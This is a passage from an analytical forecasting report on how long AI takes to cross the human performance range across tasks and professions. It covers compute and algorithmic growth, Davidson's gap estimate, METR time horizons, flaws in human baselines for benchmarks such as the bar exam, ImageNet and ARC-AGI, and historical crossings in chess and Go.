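| E | 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ | 6.1 to 9.2 | 3.5 to 5.3 |

With compute growing 4.5x a year, AI takes 3.1 years to go from average human to top expert on each task, but 9.2 years across the whole profession. If algorithms also improve 3x a year, these times fall to 1.8 and 5.3 years. When AI matches the best people at task E, it has 4 orders of magnitude more compute than it needed to match the best at task A.

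The total depends only on where the first task starts and where the last one finishes, not on the number of tasks. Fifty more tasks between A and E would leave the total at 6 OOMs, but a single task that started at 10³⁰ FLOP would raise it to 8. If widths differ, the last task to start may not be the last to finish. For example, a task that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and is 5 OOMs wide would finish after task E.

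The slowdown in compute growth also matters more for a long span. If the 6 OOM crossing began in January 2028, AI would cover 3.4 OOMs before growth slowed in 2031. The whole crossing would take 6.8 years if algorithms kept improving at 3x a year and 10.4 years if they slowed along with compute. If AI help with research sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 to 3 throughout and compute growth didn't slow, the crossing would take 2.9 to 4.4 years instead of 5.3.

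### Moravec's landscape

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of uneven progress in 1997, in a passage that *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People are very good at the skills on the peaks because their ancestors' survival depended on them, so a machine has much more to match. A task's height in the landscape corresponds to its starting point, bᵢ, in the formula.

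Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, roughly estimated some of these heights in MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second. A person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs and scaled up the result to estimate that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

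The compute needed to run a program spans more than 14 OOMs from calculation to the whole brain. These figures can't go into the formula, which uses training compute, because a pocket calculator isn't trained. But they suggest that the differences between tasks can be far larger than the width of a single task such as Go.

### From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives each cognitive task an area on Moravec's map in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. His gap is the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can "readily" perform tasks covering 20% of the total area to AI that can readily perform all of them. AI can readily perform a task if organisations could profitably rearrange their work to use the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess for the gap is the 4 OOMs given earlier, with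 1 or 8 also plausible.

The gap is close to the spread of starting points, because it compares tasks at one level of ability, good enough to replace a paid worker. It leaves out the easiest fifth of the work, and paid workers are usually better than the average adult. It also stops before AI matches the best experts, so a forecaster who wants to know when that happens has to add the width of the last task. With Davidson's gap as the spread and a width of 2 OOMs, the totals are:

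| Spread (OOMs) | Total span (OOMs) | Years, compute alone | Years with 3x algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 10 | 15.3 | 8.8 |

Some of Davidson's evidence for the gap comes from the researcher Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a range of language tests. Scores on the easiest test passed 90% about 4 OOMs before scores on the hardest if the trend was a straight line, and about 5 OOMs before if it was an S-curve. Davidson lowers this to 3 OOMs by leaving out a test that closely resembled the models' training and allowing for more efficient scaling. He then adds 2 OOMs because paid work is more varied than benchmarks, whose designers tend to choose questions that are hard but not hopeless for current models. This addition is a guess, and it makes up much of his final estimate of 5 OOMs.

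He also compares reinforcement learning with ordinary language training. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-1, but it took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, compared with 10¹⁹ for GPT-1. If some jobs need an AI that learns by trial and error and others need only a language model of the same size, their starting points could be 4 OOMs apart.

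One reason for the difference is the time it takes to get feedback on a model's work. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, but a business plan might take a year to evaluate. A year has about 30 million seconds, so if both tasks required the same number of examples, training on year-long projects would take 7.5 OOMs more compute than training on one-second decisions. Davidson expects developers to find ways around the longest delays and gives this argument little weight.

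The gap can't be larger than the distance from the first useful AI to one that can do everything. Davidson's median guess was that an AI that can do everything would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He thought AI would need at least 10²⁷ FLOP to do 20% of tasks, which leaves at most 9 orders of magnitude. His best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude if doing everything took only 10³⁰ FLOP, and rise to 5 or 6 if it took 10³⁸ or more. So anyone who expects AI to do all cognitive work soon should also expect a fairly short gap.

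### Whether the width of one task is evidence about the gap

Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs also draws on the width of the human range in single domains, such as Go. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thinks this is a category error. The gap is the highest point on the map minus the lowest, and the width of one task measures neither point. AI crossed the whole human range in many domains before it entered the range in others. The width from Go could even be too large, because only the very best players earn a living from the game, so much of the range has no economic value.

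The objection holds for Davidson's gap, which is the spread in the formula and doesn't include w. But the width of the last task still counts towards the total span, and makes up a third of it in the five-task example.

The reviewer also objects to averaging. Davidson's comparisons with brains suggest a gap of about 3 OOMs, which he acknowledges is a lower bound. If the gap is at least 3 OOMs by one argument and at least 5 by another, then it is at least 5, not 4. This criticism seems correct, although 5 OOMs is also a rough estimate. With a gap of 5 OOMs, the profession would take 6.2 years instead of 5.3, assuming algorithmic progress.

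The reviewer also argues that the gap could be larger still. If the hardest language task needs 4 OOMs more compute than the easiest, and reinforcement learning adds another 4, the total could exceed 8. That looks less likely now than when the reviewer wrote. AlphaStar's 4 OOM penalty is for a program that was trained at great length on one game. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models that already have broad knowledge, and DeepSeek used far less compute for this step than for pretraining. The penalty may still be large for work whose results can't be checked quickly.

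### Barriers to partial automation

Davidson gives an argument for a smaller gap. Giving a presentation involves research, planning, writing, checking and speaking. An AI that can only do the writing may be of little use if somebody first has to prepare a plan in exactly the right format. Companies might therefore wait to use AI until it can do nearly the whole job. If most jobs also share the same subtasks, AI would become useful for nearly all of them at about the same time.

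He illustrates this with 100 subtasks that AI masters in random order. Each job needs 90 of them, and AI is no practical help until it can do 80 of the 90. On average, AI first helps with a job when it has mastered about 89 of the 100 subtasks, and it can do the whole job only when it has mastered nearly all 100. At 1.13 OOMs a year, AI would take 3.5 years to master subtasks spread evenly over 4 OOMs. The typical job would not change for about three years, then would go from some help to full automation in less than five months.

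These barriers shorten the visible transition only by delaying its start. AI doesn't master the last subtask any sooner. The reviewer therefore doubts that a smaller gap is a good substitute for modelling the delay directly. The barriers have also turned out to be low in programming, since developers already let AI write much of their code and then review it themselves.

### How uneven AI was in 2025 and 2026

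Time horizons show some of the spread between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them for nine benchmarks in addition to its usual software tasks. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, which put computer use about two years behind.

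At 1.13 OOMs a year, a two-year lag corresponds to 2.3 OOMs of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long, which implies a larger difference of 3.6 to 4.5 OOMs. Both estimates are rough, and METR had little data on computer use. Still, two kinds of desk work alone seem to differ by 2 to 4 OOMs, so Davidson's best guess for all cognitive work looks, if anything, low.

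A forecaster can also use the lag between domains directly. If AI starts to cross the range in computer use two years after it starts in programming, and each crossing takes 1.8 years, AI takes 3.8 years to cross the range for a job that needs both. When domains progress at different speeds, this is safer than converting the lag into OOMs, because the spread changes over time. For example, the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months, so it was falling further behind. In such cases, the total time is the latest finishing date minus the earliest starting date.

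Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives examples of AI doing much worse and much better than people. OSWorld is a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded 73% of the time, and the best AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time. But AI could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

By May 2026, the best models had passed the limit of METR's software tasks, which can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon on these tasks doesn't mean AI could do two days of work in any job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score. AI did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work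 as a whole. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The broadest evidence on actual jobs is from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 41 language models attempted examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, and people with experience of the work rated the responses. The raters judged 60% of responses good enough to use without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. The models were therefore better than the average worker on some tasks and well short on others.

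Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, counting only the parts of those jobs that involve text. Because success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, the easiest and hardest job families were about two years of progress apart. The true spread must be wider, because the study covered only tasks that GPT-4 had classified as suitable for a language model, which leaves out most of Moravec's peaks, and because an average for each job family hides the differences inside it. The legal result also shows how little an exam covers, since law had the lowest success rate even though GPT-4 had done much better than GPT-3.5 on the law school admission test.

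Length was a poor guide to how hard job tasks were for AI. Doubling the length of METR's software tasks typically raises the odds of failure by about 80%, but in the results of Mertens and colleagues, doubling it raised them by only about 8%. METR treats an increase below 28% per doubling as too weak for a time horizon to mean much, so time horizons can't place most office work on Moravec's map.

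Mertens and colleagues also found that larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks, whereas newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks. Effective compute treats an OOM from scale as equivalent to an OOM from better methods. That may not hold for long tasks, so a crossing that depends on scale alone could take longer than the formula predicts.

### What an average score hides

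An average over many tasks can make a broad crossing look like a narrow one. Suppose a forecaster measures an AI's ability at each task in OOMs above the average human and then takes the mean. With effective compute at x OOMs, the mean is

(mean of x − bᵢ) = x − (mean of bᵢ)

The top expert is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the average human, so AI's mean ability across tasks takes exactly 2 OOMs to rise from one level to the other, however widely its abilities are spread. In the five-task profession with compute alone, the mean crosses the human range between years 3.1 and 6.1. A forecaster who tracked only the mean would report a crossing of 3.1 years and miss the six years of the transition before and after. At year 6.1, AI's mean ability equals that of the top experts, but AI has only just reached the average human at task E.

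Benchmark scores avoid part of this problem because they stop at 100%, so a very high ability at one task can't make up for a low one at another. An average of capped scores keeps rising until the AI reaches the cap on every task, but it doesn't show how progress differs between tasks. An AI that is halfway from average human to top expert at all five tasks would have the same average as one that has reached top expert level at two, is halfway there at a third, and is no better than the average human at the other two.

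GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it would be expected to succeed half the time on average, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success on a particular task was often far from even. A gradual rise in the average success rate could therefore come from tasks switching from failure to success one at a time. Mertens and colleagues found broad, steady gains instead of sudden jumps, which is good evidence about whole occupations but weaker evidence about any particular task.

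### Which part of the crossing matters

The start matters most to anyone who needs warning of a particular danger. An AI that can do one harmful thing as well as an expert is dangerous even if it can't do the rest of the expert's job. The forecaster should therefore use the width and starting point of that task and ignore the total span.

The middle period, when AI can do some tasks but not others, matters more for wages and economic output. Davidson calculates that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy, long before AI could do everything. A worker who mostly does tasks A and B will feel the effects years before one who mostly does task E, even if official statistics put them in the same profession.

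The end of the transition determines when an employer can do without people altogether. METR points out that the date when AI automates the whole economy, or AI research, is likely to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, if recent trends continue, AI will beat the average worker on 78% to 91% of the text-based tasks they studied. They call that pace an upper bound, and even it would leave people a good deal of work. However, AI may have most of the effects of full automation without automating every task. The reviewer compares this to the way humans use ingenuity to make up for being slower than cheetahs. An AI far better than people at some tasks might find ways around its weaknesses at others, or do useful kinds of thinking that people can't do at all.

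How early AI masters AI research, relative to other tasks, affects all the other dates. The work demands deep understanding and creativity, which suggests AI will master it late, but the reviewer notes that much of it is coding, that computers can often check the results, and that it needs little physical work. If AI mastered it halfway through the 6 OOM span and algorithms then improved five times as fast, the crossing for the whole profession would take 3.6 years. If AI research is among the last tasks to be mastered, most of the speedup comes too late to help, and the crossing takes closer to 5.3 years.

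## Dating an observed crossing

To test a predicted crossing time against history, a forecaster needs to know when an AI first matched the average human at a skill and when one first matched a top expert. For each date, the forecaster has to choose which event to record, such as the end of an AI's training or its release, and know how well people do at the same task. A mistake in either can move a date by a year or more.

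### Delays between training and use

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Ryan Lowe, an OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2023) that the company spent about six of those months making the model safer and easier to use. If GPT-4 was the first AI to reach some level, OpenAI probably had that ability in-house for months before anyone else could test for it.

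The extra work also changed what outsiders could measure. In an example from *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an expert asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home. An early version of GPT-4 gave the steps, and the released version refused. Anyone who tested only the released version might have concluded that it lacked the knowledge.

Developers still hold models back. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic used results from unreleased models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra that October. OpenAI gave the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations first (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). If a shelved model is the first to reach some level, the public record won't show that level until another model reaches it.

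A system can also be tested before it is released. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. With far more computing power, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle, it scored 88%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that versions OpenAI released later did worse, with one scoring 53%. Whether AI had reached, say, 70% by the end of 2024 depends on whether unreleased systems count and what cost per puzzle is allowed.

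Developers sometimes withdraw a model before a new test can be run on it. Partly for this reason, METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models when it revised its software tasks in January 2026.

Widespread use comes even later. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker describes a simple model in which people get a fixed share of cases wrong while AI's error rate falls exponentially. AI adds nothing until it makes fewer errors than people, and most of its benefit arrives soon afterwards. If its error rate halved every year, half the possible benefit would come in the first year after it passed people and three quarters within two. Under this model, adoption would be a good guide to when AI passed people.

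In practice, organisations adopt AI slowly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, expected the AI of the time to take another 5 to 10 years to spread. They cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its reasoning mode. The simple model also ignores price, and a cheap AI may come into use before it's as good as the people it replaces. Dating a crossing by adoption can therefore put it years too late or somewhat too early.

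### When a delay changes the crossing time

A delay matters only if it differs between the two ends. If d is the time between an AI reaching a level and the event that the forecaster records,

observed crossing time = T + d(top) − d(bottom)

In the standard example, where T is 3.1 years, different delays give these results:

| Delay at the bottom | Delay at the top | Observed crossing time |
|---|---|---|
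| None | None | 3.1 years |
| 7 months | 7 months | 3.1 years |
| 7 months | 19 months | 4.1 years |
| 19 months | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| None | 5 to 10 years | 8.1 to 13.1 years |

The last row is what happens if a forecaster dates the bottom by a laboratory result and the top by widespread use.

Release dates are usually the best choice for both the start and the end of a crossing. They are public, and Epoch AI also uses them to estimate how fast training compute grows. If developers held each new model back a little longer than the last, observed crossings would lengthen, but so would predicted ones, because compute would seem to grow more slowly. If developers held back only models with a particular dangerous skill, the prediction would not adjust for the delay. For that skill, the date when training ended is better, if the developer has published it.

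Infrequent tests also add error. If a contest is held yearly and AI first passes the human score in 2014, it could have reached that level any time since the 2013 contest.

### Percentiles from the wrong population

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said the model scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, examined where that figure came from. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. The exam has no official percentiles, but a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

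Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Their scores are lower, so the same result earns a higher percentile. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with three other groups:

| People compared with GPT-4 | GPT-4's percentile overall | SDs from the median | GPT-4's percentile on essays |
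|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | +1.3 | not given |
| July candidates | 68th | +0.5 | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | +0.3 | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | −0.1 | 15th |

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored above the average person who sits the exam but just below the average newly qualified lawyer, so whether it had passed the bottom of the human range depends on which of the two marks that point. The gap between the first and last rows is about 1.4 SDs. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, that is roughly 1.2 OOMs of compute, or 1.8 years if compute grows 4.5x a year. This estimate is approximate because scores vary less among people who passed than among everyone who took the exam.

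The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but his basic point about February candidates seems right. The researchers mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but found problems with how they graded its essays.

Even a correct percentile on the bar exam might not be enough to date a crossing in law. People sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 could draw on much of the huge amount of text it was trained on. The exam also tests general legal principles and little of what a practising lawyer does.

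### Baselines from one or two people

The best-known human score in image recognition comes from a single person. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at the label of each photograph, from 1,000 categories. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), one annotator labelled 1,500 images and got 5.1% wrong, while a second labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

The best program trained on the contest's own images had an error rate of 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. Programs therefore passed the second annotator's measured score in 2013 but hadn't passed the first annotator's by 2014. The second annotator's score covers only 258 images, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 16%. A program that used extra training data reached 15.3% in 2012, so AI could have passed this annotator in 2012, 2013 or 2014.

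More images would reduce that uncertainty but wouldn't show where these two people rank among everyone else. A forecaster can't treat the 12.0% as the average human's result and the 5.1% as the top expert's just because one is higher. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) criticise a study that used only one annotator to claim that AI had beaten people at classifying images. They recommend recruiting enough people with the right level of expertise, excluding members of the research team, and reporting how much participants' scores vary.

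Wrong labels are a further problem. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images also contained objects from more than one category. With the new labels, models trained on ImageNet gained up to 1.2 percentage points in accuracy, while general-purpose models that accept images gained 5 to 6.

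The ImageNet-trained models had probably learned the original labellers' habits, including some of their mistakes. Human annotators see far fewer of the labels, so the labelling errors probably lowered their scores more than the models' scores. If so, the recorded human error rate is too high, and AI passed people later than the published scores suggest.

### What a human score of 100% means

ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, has a much larger human sample. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in person. However, the results support several different baselines:

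| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of tasks in the final benchmark that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate on the final benchmark, averaged by task |
| 66% | Success rate across all attempts at the final benchmark |
| 62% | Success rate across all attempts, including tasks later discarded |
| 60% | Average score announced at launch |
| 53% or lower | Estimated average on the tasks used to rank AI systems |

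The 60% figure appears in news coverage of the launch, such as *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (Johnivan, 2025). The lowest estimate comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post. It uses a reading from a chart that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each ranking task solved it.

The 100% figure combines the successes of many people, each of whom saw only some of the tasks. No individual is known to have scored 100%. The designers also dropped any task that fewer than two people had solved, which raised the figure. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a given kind of task. If nine people try each one, about 26% of those tasks will still have two or more solvers by chance and stay in the benchmark.

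In late 2025, a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, at $31 per task. That is above the average human score if the average is 53%, but below it if the average is 60%. Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, above every average in the table. Neither result shows when AI reaches the top of the human range, because nobody has published a top human solver's score on the whole set.

The participants may also have been capable of better results. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn the most by skipping difficult tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes tests of a newer set of puzzle games with similar pay, reports that a few participants rushed through with minimal effort. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a distinction between performance, what people do on a test, and competence, what they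 are able to do. Weak incentives lower performance, and a baseline that is too low makes AI seem to reach a level earlier than it did.

For ARC-AGI-1, the choice of people made an even larger difference. Two people scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) tested more than 1,700 online workers, paid about $10 each, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. The puzzle sets differ, but differences between the people probably explain much of the gap.

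A baseline can also change after the tests begin. ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of moves an AI needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 participants, announced that each level's baseline would change from the second-best player to the median player, mainly to reduce the effect of luck. AI scores rose by only about half a percentage point, but the change still matters for dating a crossing, because an AI could match the median player before it matches the second-best of about ten people.

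### Human times that nobody measured

To calculate time horizons, METR needs to know how long skilled people take on every task, and times for long tasks are expensive to collect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

METR thinks even the measured times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because its participants know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so if the measured times were twice as long as an expert's, AI would seem to reach any given horizon about four months early.

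Most of the unmeasured times are for long tasks, so errors in them mainly affect the later date and therefore change the crossing time. If this error affected short and long tasks equally, it would move both dates by the same amount and leave the crossing time unchanged.

New tasks can also change the results considerably. When METR updated its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The gap between them grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, although neither model had changed.

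### Leaked questions and tests that are too easy

An AI may do well on a test because its developers trained it on the questions, deliberately or not. This is called contamination, and it makes AI appear to reach a level earlier than it did. Later models are more likely to have been trained on published questions, so contamination tends to shift the date for top experts more than the date for average humans, which makes the crossing look too short.

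Keeping the questions secret helps, but information can still leak. The organisers of ARC-AGI-1 used the same 100 private puzzles in contests from 2020 to 2024. Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants received about 10,000 scores on those puzzles, which let them gradually adjust their programs to the set. Brute force was also a problem. The best entry in 2020 solved only 20% of the puzzles, but all the teams' entries combined solved 49%, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible rules.

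A test can also be too easy to measure the top of the range. Able people could solve more than 97% of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort, so a score of 98% could come from a good solver or from the best in the world. If people below top-expert level can reach the maximum score, the recorded date for AI reaching top-expert level will be too early.

Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect, because a perfect solver then loses points. This problem is worst in tests made of questions that earlier AI systems were marked wrong on, since some of their answers were correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test of this kind, have a wrong label. For images from outside ImageNet itself, that estimate relies on a single volunteer.

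Small errors in a human score also matter more near a test's maximum score. If scores follow an S-curve in log compute with a ceiling of 100%, they rise about 8.6 times more slowly at 97% than at 50%. A 2-point error in a top expert's score near 97% would then shift the compute estimate by about the same factor as a 17-point error in an average person's score near 50%.

### How much a wrong baseline matters

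The easiest way to compare these errors is to express them in OOMs of compute. A baseline misplaced by 0.5 OOMs moves a date by

0.5 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77 years

That is about nine months if compute grows 4.5x a year. If the bottom and the top each have an independent error of this size, the error in the crossing time is

√(0.77² + 0.77²) ≈ 1.1 years

The standard example would then take 3.1 years, give or take 1.1. If algorithms also improve 3x a year, both numbers shrink in proportion, to 1.8 years, give or take 0.6. An observed crossing of 2.5 years would fit either prediction fairly well.

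The relative error depends only on the width of the range, falling from 71% for 1 OOM to 35% for 2 OOMs and 18% for 4 OOMs. Skills with a narrow range are therefore poor tests of the prediction, even though AI crosses that range quickly and many of the examples involve such skills.

Errors that affect both ends of the crossing in the same direction partly cancel. If weak incentives lowered every participant's score by the equivalent of 0.5 OOMs of training compute, both dates would be nine months early, but the crossing time would still be right. This is a good reason to take both baselines from the same study. If the average comes from paid volunteers and the top score from a champion who cares about winning, the effect of weak incentives no longer cancels.

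Published standards make it easier to judge how large the error might be. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people set the human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Older baselines often lack these details, so a forecaster may have to assume a wide margin of error.

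### A checklist for dating a crossing

- Decide who counts as the average human and who counts as the top expert before looking at any AI scores.
- Record the same kind of event at both ends, preferably public release, and note any relevant model that a developer held back or restricted.
- Give each date as a range, from the last test that AI failed to the first that it passed.
- Find out how many people set each baseline, how the researchers chose and paid them, and how much their scores varied.
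- Check that the people and the AI had the same tasks, information and number of attempts.
- Look for leaked questions, wrong answers in the marking key and a maximum score below top-expert level.
- Convert the remaining doubt about each baseline into OOMs and then into months, and report the crossing time with that error.

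## Comparing predicted with observed crossing times

AI has already crossed the human range in several games and a few other skills, so we can compare how long it took with what the formula predicts. The longest records come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI. It covers six cases:

| Skill | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the human record, 2006 | 49 |
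| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best in the world, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 10 to 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |

The early dates are the least reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957 because a graph by Hans Moravec shows a program that year with an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level, but Moravec gave no source. The end date of 2006 is firmer, because a program called Rybka then had a rating of 2902, above Garry Kasparov's human record of 2851. AI Impacts didn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov because winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player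 overall.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the 1980s, because programs rarely played in human tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* puts the end of the crossing in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title without ever beating him, after he withdrew through illness.

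*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends its measurement below the top human level, at AlphaStar's win over a professional who finished about 13th in that year's standings. The measurement also starts with the original game and ends with its sequel.

### Starting from an average player

Most of these crossings start with a beginner, while the human range in this report starts with an average person. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts the average chess club player's rating at about 1500, and the program MacHack at about the same level in the mid-1960s. Starting at that level shortens the chess crossing from 49 years to about 40.

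A crossing can look quick when it is measured from a much higher starting level. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best player, according to AI Impacts. The group guesses that the whole range, starting from beginner level, would have taken at least a decade.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts generalized from the games in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She argued that if narrow AI usually takes a long time to cross the human range, general AI will probably also take some time to get from the least skilled paid work to AI research. She reasoned that combining many narrow skills that each improve gradually wouldn't produce a sudden rise in overall ability, and she saw no clear reason why a more general method should improve faster than a narrow one.

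But Grace gave reasons why board games might mislead. General AI might depend more on better algorithms and training data than chess did. It might also gain more from extra compute. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo each time their hardware doubled in speed, while she roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo. A doubling is about 7 standard deviations of brain size, which corresponds to roughly 2 standard deviations of intelligence, given a correlation of about one third between the two. She converted that to 300 Elo using another author's unjustified guess.

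Her second reason now looks important. Davidson's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which came out two years later, was 300 to 700 Elo per doubling of training compute. If newer methods gain that much from compute, the decades that chess took are weak evidence of how long they will need.

### Why chess and Go took decades

A width of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude takes 1.5 to 4.6 years to cross if compute grows 4.5x a year. Chess took about 40 years because the compute available to programs grew much more slowly and improved their play less.

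Thompson and colleagues provide the figures for a rough test. Going from 1500 to the human record of 2851 is a gain of about 1,350 Elo. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power, that takes 5.6 OOMs, and chess programs gained 0.14 OOMs a year:

5.6 / 0.14 = 40 years

That matches the observed time almost exactly, but it isn't an independent prediction, because the Elo gain and the growth rate both come from the history of the same programs. A better test uses a figure from before the crossing ended. When the Deep Blue team planned its hardware, it expected to gain 200 Elo from each tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, the crossing would need 6.75 OOMs and take 48 years. Better algorithms could explain why it took eight years less.

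These OOMs measure computing power during play, so the result can't confirm a width in training compute. It does support the idea of dividing a width by a growth rate. It also lets us separate the effect of slow growth from the effect of small gains:

| Elo gained per doubling of compute | OOMs for 1,350 Elo | Years at 1.38x a year | Years at 4.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73, as in chess programs | 5.6 | 40 | 8.5 |
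| 300, as in Grace's brain estimate | 1.4 | 9.7 | 2.1 |

Faster growth alone would have cut the crossing from 40 years to 8.5, and larger gains alone would have cut it to 9.7. Both together would have cut it to about two years, which is within the range for a width of 1 to 3 OOMs. The second row is hypothetical because no chess program of that era improved so quickly with compute.

Chess programs also wasted much of the compute they had. *Measuring hardware overhang* calculates that Stockfish, a modern chess program, could match the supercomputer Deep Blue on a 1994 home computer. The post puts the gain from modern algorithms at two orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of progress.

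Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess, but Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. Hardware and algorithms both improved steadily for decades, so fitting a line to strength and compute probably attributes some of the gains from better programs to compute. If Grace is right, the crossing would have taken much longer than 40 years with compute alone.

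Home computers crossed this range faster. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a machine rated 1631 in 1984 and shows a program on an ordinary PC passing human level by 2005, 21 years later. Home computers were catching up with larger machines, since Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov eight years earlier, and their programmers could probably borrow methods that others had developed on those machines.

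The same calculation for Go predicts a crossing time of 38 years. The gap between an intermediate amateur and the best player is 2,800 Elo, which takes 11.4 OOMs at 246 Elo per OOM, and Go programs gained about 0.30 OOMs a year. The observed crossing took more than 30 years, even though it is measured from a lower starting point, a beginner.

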